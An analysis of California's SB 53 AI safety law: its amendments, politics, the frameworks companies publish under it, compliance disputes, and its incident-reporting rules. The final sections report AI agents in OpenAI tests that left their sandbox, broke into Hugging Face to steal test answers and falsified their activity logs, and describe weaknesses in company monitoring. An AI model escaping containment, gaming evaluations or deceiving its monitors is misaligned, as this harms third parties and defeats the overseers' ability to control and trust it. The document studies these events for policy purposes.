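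The committee also added three tiers of fines. The lowest was for unknowing violations that endangered no one, such as a late report, which a company would have had 30 days to correct before being fined. The highest was for knowing violations that put lives at risk. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could fully shut down a model they controlled, but the bill, unlike SB 1047, did not require that ability. The committee approved all this over the technology industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

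### What the late amendments removed

Most of these additions lasted less than two months. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments on 29 August, and the Assembly amended it again on 5 September. The table draws on the July analysis and *SB 53* (2025), written in September by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Provision | July, after the committee's changes | September |
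|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Power to update the definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
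| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property loss | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| A model reaching a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Ability to shut a model down | Developer must disclose it | No such duty |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to Cal OES |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Only employees who work on critical safety risks |

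The September text also barred cities and counties from making their own frontier AI rules. It was stricter than the July amendments in one respect, because it gave some basic duties to frontier developers below the revenue line, which those amendments had left out. It also kept a July change that had broadened the bill, when the committee lowered the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener at a hearing where he got a hundred, since "every life is sacred". The San Francisco Public Press dates the lower figure to September, but it already appears in the July amendments.

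The committee's staff wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but it is difficult to tell who requested each cut. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from talks involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener spoke with TechNet, a trade association for large technology companies. When the newspaper asked who had requested individual edits and why, his staff said they were "unable to answer". Five days after the Assembly vote, Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details.

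Trade associations were still complaining in September about the fines, the incident deadlines and the whistleblower rules, so they presumably pushed for the cuts in those areas. Nobody has publicly claimed responsibility for removing the audits. Cost may explain one smaller change, which sent incident reports to Cal OES instead of the attorney general. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) says the state Department of Justice estimated that its work under the bill would take eight staff and about $2 million a year, which the department said it could not absorb.

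Removing the audits probably weakened the bill more than cutting the fines did. A fine of any size works only if the state finds out about the violation, and without audits the state has to rely on the company's own publications, an employee who speaks up, or an accident. Removing them changed nothing before 2030, though, and the legislature could still restore them before then. The audits were also narrow, since a company with an undemanding protocol could have passed easily.

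### The coalitions of 2025

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with a policy group called the Secure AI Project. Thomas Woodside, an expert at the Secure AI Project, defended the bill in the expert group's terms, as "evidence-generating policy" for a technology whose harms nobody can yet predict.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than 50 supporters of SB 53 in September. Besides AI safety groups, they included the state's labor federation, the University of California, and organizations for parents and children such as Common Sense Media. The committee listed nine opponents, four of which said they would drop their opposition if Wiener made further changes. By comparison, the San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations against SB 1047. The number of interested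 companies fell by less than these counts suggest, because a trade association can represent hundreds of them, but far fewer chose to oppose SB 53 under their own names.

Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, wrote in support of SB 53. It argued that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and several competitors already did, and that without a law, companies under competitive pressure might cut back on safety work and disclosure. The argument was partly self-interested, since rivals that published less would have to change more. It still holds, because a company can most easily abandon a voluntary commitment when a competitor has done so.

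OpenAI did not ask for a veto this time. In a letter to Newsom, it said that the state should treat a company as compliant if it followed federal or international frameworks, which in practice meant mainly European ones. The final law allows this only for incident reporting and only for federal rules. Cal OES may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

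Google took no public position. Meta started a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, to resist regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of SB 1047, is not on the list of registered opponents of SB 53, and neither are OpenAI, Google and Meta. Large firms can leave opposing a bill to their associations, so their absence from the list doesn't mean they approved of it.

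The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote a joint letter that was friendlier than the Chamber's attacks of 2024. They thanked Wiener for the amendments and asked for more. Their best argument was that the bill should apply according to a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and they could quote the expert group in support. The argument was sound, though odd coming from the Chamber, whose poll the year before had warned voters about fines on small startups. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million had made the problem worse.

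The other complaints were weaker. The associations objected to a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, although the bill tied the amount to the violation's severity. They also said existing law already protected whistleblowers, overlooking the group's point about conduct that is dangerous but legal. Their request for time to correct mistakes was stronger. The July version had given companies 30 days to correct the least serious violations, but the rewrite that lowered the fines removed that provision.

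### The votes and the signing message

The final text had its only committee hearing on 11 September, the day before the Assembly voted. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Bauer-Kahan said the bill had come back because the Assembly had substantially amended it since July. She allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes apiece. Diane Dixon, a Republican from Newport Beach, asked Wiener how legislators could know they would not stifle innovation. He answered that a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction than this "very light touch" bill.

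Most of these counts come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Senate, first passage | 37 | 0 |
| 16 July | Assembly privacy committee | 10 | 0 |
| 29 August | Assembly appropriations committee | 11 | 1 |
| 11 September | Assembly privacy committee, second hearing | 12 | 1 |
| 12 September | Assembly, final passage | 59 | 7 |
| 13 September | Senate, agreement to the Assembly's changes | 29 | 8 |

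Published accounts disagree about the Assembly vote. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025), lists 59 members in favor and seven against. The San Francisco Public Press reported 57–7, and a law firm's summary, Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025), gave 45–7. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses also printed 45–7 but noted that the roll call was not yet available, so that figure was probably an early tally.

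SB 53 won 11 more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 had, but its final Senate count was almost the same as SB 1047's 30–9 in 2024. Because support rose noticeably in only one chamber, the milder text probably did not transform opinion in the legislature, although an election had changed some of the members between the two bills.

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. His message to the Senate, *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), called the expert report a "roadmap" and the law a blueprint for places beyond California. Much of the message concerned federal policy. Newsom justified state action by the lack of national standards and urged the legislature to align the law with any federal standards that matched its protections.

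He did not mention SB 1047 or his objections to it. He wrote that the new law would empower the state "to act quickly to protect public safety", which overstates what it does. Cal OES receives reports under SB 53, but the law gives it no power to order a company to do anything. The leaders of the expert group were more cautious, saying in a joint statement released by the governor the same day that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

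### Why this bill became law

The simplest explanation for Newsom's signature is that SB 53 required much less than SB 1047. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* gives this explanation in its title. If it is right, we would expect Newsom's office to have pressed for cuts, and Newsom to have resisted any later bill that brought back audits or liability. His office did take part in the September talks, and Wiener publicly thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". But it is unclear how much the bill had to be narrowed to win his signature. The July version already left out liability and any ban on releasing a model, so Newsom might have signed it with the audits included.

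Newsom could also point to a report by experts he had chosen, one of them a prominent critic of the earlier bill. If the report explains the law, the law should follow the experts' advice, including the parts that industry disliked. It does so on incident reporting and, to a degree, on whistleblowers. But the legislature deleted the audits, which served one of the experts' main recommendations, and kept a revenue threshold of the kind they had warned against. The report explains the bill's timing and subjects very well, since Wiener waited for it and then built the July text around it, but it does not explain how strict the law is.

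A third account is that the industry had split. On this account, a leading developer's support made the difference, and Newsom would have hesitated without it. Anthropic's endorsement surely helped, but Anthropic had told him in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and he still vetoed that bill. The quieter opposition from everyone else seems to have mattered more, and it was at least partly a result of SB 53's milder text.

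The threat of federal preemption may also have influenced the governor's decision. The US Senate had voted 99–1 in July to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, but the idea was "back in play" by the time SB 53 reached him, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). A governor who feared a ban might want a moderate law in place quickly, to show that states could regulate AI sensibly, and he would want it to fit with federal rules. The signing message closely matches this reasoning. But the same threat could justify a veto, since there is little point in provoking the industry for a law Congress may soon cancel, so the threat alone does little to explain why he signed.

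The last explanation is that the bill mostly wrote existing company practice into law. If so, the cuts should have fallen on whatever went beyond that practice, and the law should have changed little at companies that already published safety policies. The first prediction mostly holds. Independent audits and public reports on internal use would have been new burdens for most developers, and both were cut. The requirement to publish safety plans stayed, and Anthropic said it and its competitors already had such plans. But two new provisions also remained in the law: a duty to report incidents to the state and possible fines for developers that break their own published plans.

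This last account overlaps a good deal with the first, since a bill is mild largely because it requires companies to do what they already do. Together they probably explain most of the difference between 2024 and 2025, with the report providing the occasion for the change. Newsom had most likely decided in substance by 5 September, when the Assembly adopted a text his office had helped negotiate.

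## Published safety frameworks and model reports under SB 53

SB 53's central requirement is that each large frontier developer write, publish and follow its own standard for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework. The framework doesn't need official approval, and officials can't reject it for being too weak.

### What a company has to publish

Under the text archived by AGORA, the framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters:

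- drawing on national and international standards and on industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
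- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff carry all this out;
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The law sets no minimum for any of these items. A company that promised to consult outside testers "where appropriate" would probably satisfy the third-party item as fully as one that let three independent laboratories block a release.

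The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification.

Suppose a company has promised that outside biologists will test any model that scores above 60% on an exam about handling viruses. Its new model scores 70%, but the biologists cannot start for two months. Releasing the model before they test it would violate the framework, and the attorney general could seek a fine. But the company could instead amend the framework to let its own staff run the test, explain that outside testers are scarce, and then release the model lawfully. The public might not learn of the amendment before the release, because the company has 30 days after the change to publish it. A court might hold the company to the version on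 its website on the day of release, but the statute doesn't say which version applies.

### Model reports, internal use and redactions

A developer must publish its report on a new or substantially modified frontier model no later than the day it releases the model. Large developers must summarize their risk assessments and give the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already published with a new model.

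Release here means making the model available to outsiders, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model that only the company's own staff use needs no public report, however capable it is. This gap is important because companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for companies' safety teams.

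SB 53 addresses that period by requiring large developers to send Cal OES confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. Cal OES must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

The law doesn't specify what a summary should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on the subject and proposed that companies cover each model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safeguards on it and who oversees it. Companies don't have to adopt that outline. The framework must explain how the company assesses risks from internal use, so the company can't skip the assessment, but it could still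 do one that is too superficial to produce a detailed summary.

Companies may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Companies make these decisions themselves, and no official routinely checks them. Some redactions have an obvious justification. For example, a description of how a company monitors its models for bad behavior could help someone, or conceivably a model, evade the monitoring. But outsiders need that description to judge whether the monitoring works.

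### The frameworks in force in 2026

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. By then, twenty companies had promised to publish one, sixteen of them at a 2024 summit in Seoul. SB 53 may not apply to all twelve, because some may never have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

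Anthropic wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53. The company's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the framework as covering cyberattacks, the four types of weapon named in the statute, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be. Breaking that policy is therefore not in itself a breach of SB 53, although a misleading public statement about it could be. According to the website TensorFeed, OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its existing Preparedness Framework.

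*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the most detailed evidence of how these documents have changed. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' policies that could still be found and traced individual commitments from one version to the next. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, how binding a commitment was, what triggered it or what would follow from a test result. The table shows the changes that five large American developers made in 2026. The "weakened" column includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document.

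| New version | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (voluntary) | 56 | 4 | 26 | Announcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | List of changes |
| Meta, version 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | List of changes |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | List of changes |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | None found |

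These counts give trivial and serious changes equal weight, so the wording of the commitments is more informative. Meta had promised not to release a model rated "high" risk in testing until it had reduced the risk to moderate. It now promises to release such a model only with safeguards and strong evidence that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta's list of changes describes this as a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", though the practical difference may be small.

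Anthropic's change was larger. It had committed to pausing the training of sufficiently capable models until its security was adequate. It announced that it was giving up such unilateral commitments, and under version 3.0 it will delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Microsoft changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, saying this aligned with "regulatory obligations." SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers both require a yearly review, so the legal minimum seems to have led Microsoft to lower its own standard.

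xAI's framework of 30 December 2025, published two days before SB 53 took effect, contained a numerical limit. The company would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. That is an undemanding limit, but an outsider could check it. Six months later xAI replaced it with a general promise to decide whether each "systemic risk" was acceptable. SB 53's fines for broken promises may have encouraged the change. But "systemic risk" is the European Union's term, so European rules may be the better explanation.

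Zhu found no published explanation of the June revision. If SB 53 covers xAI and the company gave no justification elsewhere, it seems to have missed the 30-day deadline, though Zhu does not accuse it of that.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had fuller frameworks than before, and called Anthropic's comparatively detailed. It also said the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The institute attributed the companies' work on the frameworks to approaching deadlines in both the US and Europe, so SB 53 was only part of the reason for it.

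No published study appears to have scored the companies against SB 53 itself. The closest is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management. These criteria go well beyond the statute's requirements, so a company could score badly on them and still comply fully with the law.

### Whether readers can tell what changed

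SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list what it changed. Zhu tested how much a reader would learn from the companies' own accounts of their revisions. The eight revisions with such an account contained 392 material changes. For 252 of them (64%), a reader could not learn from the account what had changed and in which direction. The accounts mentioned the general type of commitment for 134 of these changes and gave no hint of the other 118.

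Companies' accounts of the changes failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to conceal the changes, since the people who write these accounts may care most about what is new.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Anthropic's Claude models coded the commitments under Zhu's direction, and no second person independently checked the results. The figure also depends on how finely one divides a document, and falls from 64% to 49% when counted by section. The finding that companies disclose weakenings less often is more robust because it held in seven of the eight revisions.

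The law's justification rule had no visible effect on how clear the accounts were. The figure was 60% for the three revisions before 2026 and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend, and the later ones include Anthropic's voluntary policy and a revision by Naver, a South Korean company.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, or to publish a redline, a copy with all the edits marked. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of its voluntary policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Its compliance framework includes a list of changes covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't compare them with the list. SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep old versions online. Adding that requirement would be useful and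 would cost companies little.

One of Anthropic's commitments became vaguer when it moved from the voluntary policy to the enforceable compliance framework. In the voluntary policy, Anthropic expected independent validation, sample-based audits of security controls and tests by renowned outside experts. In the compliance framework, it wrote that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed." Its announcement of version 3.0 did not mention that the commitment had moved.

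### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known accusation of a breach came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman described as the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not followed that framework.

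OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous." It said the framework required the safeguards only when a high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its experts' judgment indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model, and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

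The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified its framework before the release. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, which is the weakest point in its case. It relied on substitute tests, which could show at most that the model had not displayed the ability. Whether that is enough depends on what the framework required, and OpenAI both wrote the ambiguous sentence and interpreted it. SB 53 protects statements that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That exception could cover OpenAI's public statements about its compliance, but not its separate duty to follow the framework.

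The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The attorney general does not appear to have brought any public case under SB 53's disclosure rules during the law's first eleven months, so nobody yet knows how a court would read an unclear framework. Courts often resolve ambiguity in a contract against the party that wrote it. If they did the same with frameworks, companies would have a good reason to write clearly.

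This episode supports both sides of the argument over disclosure. A small outside group compared two public documents and found a possible violation within days, which is how a disclosure law is supposed to work. But the dispute then depended on what the model could do, and OpenAI itself had run the most relevant tests and made the most relevant judgments.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

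Two reviews by METR show how much more outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. Both concern Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published with redactions in August under its voluntary policy. The chapter on misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) takes up more than 60 pages, whereas SB 53 would have required only a confidential summary of any such assessment of internal use.

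To write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's staff read Anthropic's internal version of the report but saw no other evidence. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

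Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving the examples out, and it did not stop METR from reporting this conclusion, although it had the right to veto the whole review. But this finding matters most for SB 53, because even a careful reader of the public report would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring.

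METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review covered the danger that AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic shared extensive internal data along with the private version of the report. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. A company that writes its own thresholds is also the first to decide whether a model has crossed one, and in this case informed outsiders were less sure of the answer than the company was.

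Other developers have also allowed some outside scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise, joined by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, that assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. All of this access was voluntary. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far third parties were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

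### Whether disclosure reduces risk

Supporters argue that publishing a safety commitment obliges a company to keep it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it emphasized that companies would face penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. When it later published its own framework, it added that companies could no longer abandon such practices "quietly" as competition grew. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

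Anthropic's claim is half right. A company cannot lawfully ignore its framework or stop publishing one, but it can abandon a particular commitment by amending the document, and Zhu's evidence suggests it can do so fairly quietly. The law adds most when a company has made specific commitments and finds them inconvenient only once a release is imminent, because amending the framework at that point invites attention. It adds little if the company's commitments were vague from the start. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because companies choose their own plan and can change it.

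A sharper criticism is that a published plan is not evidence of safety. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rated the law "partial" on three of ten principles, "vague" on five and "absent" on two, and concluded that it delivers only "disclosure of intentions." Some of those scores have little to do with catastrophic risk, since the analysis also marked the law down for ignoring intellectual property in training data. But its main criticism applies to the frameworks, which set out what a company plans to do. The model reports go further because they must include results, though only in the company's own summary.

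The other main argument for disclosure, made by Newsom's expert group, is that it produces evidence for better laws later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 on this ground in *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing the law that the Carnegie Endowment published in November. They warn that if the state legislates too early, it may entrench rules that don't work, and if it waits, it may act too late. The writing group included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the expert group and has since joined Anthropic, and another member who now works at Cal OES.

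Carnegie's approach also relies on government bodies to verify what companies disclose, but SB 53 gives them few ways to do so. Cal OES has no express power to test a model, inspect a company or demand the data behind a summary. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation, but needs some reason to open one. The evidence may also not reach the legislators who would write the next law. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, but it makes no such provision for the summaries on internal use, which cover the models the public knows least about.

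Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and want California to build its capacity to evaluate models. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. SB 53 doesn't authorize any agency to set that level. Cal OES could publish advice, but companies would be free to ignore it. Only the legislature, or the courts if the attorney general sued over a vague framework, could make a binding decision.

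## Incident reports and whistleblower protection, and the 2026 hack that SB 53 missed

Companies write their own frameworks and model reports, so these documents seldom reveal anything a company would rather keep quiet. SB 53 gives the state two other sources of information by requiring developers to report serious incidents to Cal OES and protecting certain employees who report dangers. The incident rules had their first real test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models under internal testing broke into another company's systems. State officials concluded that the law had not required OpenAI to tell them.

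### What developers must report, and when

Under the text of SB 53 archived by AGORA, a critical safety incident is any of four events:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changing or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
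- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to bring out such deception.

A single injury is enough to meet the clauses on weights and loss of control. The clause on catastrophic risk requires over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has been harmed.

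If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and offered them to a terrorist group, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt, although a warning would be most useful before then.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so if a model is about to injure someone for the first time, SB 53 requires no warning unless the deception clause applies.

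Both deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, and the law doesn't require the company to look for incidents beyond what it promises in its own framework.

The report can be short. Cal OES has to ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

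Cal OES or the attorney general can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from the public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the governor and the legislature an annual account of the incidents in anonymized, combined form. Because the law covers only a handful of companies, officials may have to leave out many details to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

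SB 53 doesn't specify how Cal OES should respond to a report. In August 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect, the agency's cybersecurity center was still writing its procedures for serious AI incidents, according to testimony in a hearing transcript published by CalMatters.

### SB 1047's wider definition

SB 1047 would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident". The bill's text, also archived by AGORA, defined this as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm through one of the following:

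- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident to the attorney general even if nobody had been hurt. They would have had 72 hours from when they learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. This deadline would have applied in the example of the stolen weights.

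A definition this wide also has drawbacks. AI systems often do things their users didn't ask for, and a company would have had to decide within 72 hours which of these events raised the risk of a catastrophe. A cautious company might have reported far more than the state could usefully read. SB 53 gave developers the 15 days that Anthropic had requested in 2024, but it also narrowed the definition, a change that mattered much more in 2026 than the longer deadline.

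### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little or no supervision. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and no human directed it.

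OpenAI's John Lindsay described the hack to two Assembly committees on 10 August. He said the models included a research prototype used only inside the company, and that the tests ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agents took its customers' data or gained broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

Jonathan Snow, who leads the homeland security division at Cal OES, told the committees that OpenAI had detected similar behavior in the weeks before the attack and had not fixed the problem in time. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited their work to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it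 had handled the problem. Their findings therefore mostly cover what the agents did rather than what OpenAI knew and when.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 logs from its own tests, where it found three intrusions. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that an outside contractor had mistakenly left a test connected to the internet. The models had been told there was no connection, and they got into the systems of three real organizations whose names resembled those in the test. Guru stressed that the models had not broken out of anything, because the connection was already open. Meta also disclosed unauthorized access by its own models. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident in May, when agents took over a German website.

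Anthropic found its cases only because it searched for them. If they had been reportable under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period would have started when the search found them, no matter how long ago the intrusions took place.

### Why the state said the hack was not reportable

Snow told the committees that the OpenAI hack had not met SB 53's threshold, and that the state had learned of these incidents through voluntary disclosure. He didn't go through the definition clause by clause. The analysis here is a reading of the statute, which no court has yet interpreted.

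The law covers the hack only if at least one of the models was a frontier model, which seems likely for OpenAI's most capable systems. OpenAI had not released the prototype, but that makes no difference because the definition of a critical safety incident doesn't mention release, and the reporting form must include a question about internal use.

The clause on model weights doesn't cover the hack. The agents acted outside their test environment, but there is no sign that anyone copied or altered their weights, and nobody was injured.

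Loss of control is a better description of what happened. SB 53 doesn't define the term, and Lindsay declined to say whether it applied while OpenAI's investigation was under way. In ordinary language, a company has lost control of a model that attacks a business the company never meant to attack. But the clause also requires death or bodily injury, so the hack falls outside it however one defines the term.

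The hack also resembled two dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. However, it caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury. According to Mission Local, the METR report found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack. Mission Local's summary of the law makes this exception sound wider than it is by describing reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

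The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that it had lowered the safeguards for the test and that, as Lindsay testified, these conditions did not represent normal use. But hundreds of agents had attacked a real company and falsified records of their activity, and the same abilities could do enormous damage to a hospital network or a power company. That is a respectable argument for treating the hack as reportable, and Cal OES's public statements don't address it. Snow testified before METR's report came out. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't address the falsified logs.

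Anthropic's three cases are more clearly outside the law's scope. Guru said the models believed they were still in an exercise, so they were not trying to deceive the company. One of the models was also not a frontier model.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She made its thresholds sound higher than they are, since SB 53 has no spending test and a single injury can be enough. But her conclusion holds, at least on the state's own reading of the law. When she asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal, Snow talked about working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. She said the companies' voluntary accounts would probably help the state more than the reports SB 53 requires.

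### How SB 1047 would have treated the hack

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. The bill's text supports him, but this is also only an interpretation, and the bill never took effect. The interpretation assumes that OpenAI's models met the bill's compute and cost thresholds.

The clause on a critical failure of controls fits most clearly. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to keep the models away from other companies' systems, and it failed. The clause on autonomous behavior probably fits too, because OpenAI had not asked the agents to hack Hugging Face, though it could say that it had asked them to hack. The clauses on escaped weights and on use for critical harm don't apply.

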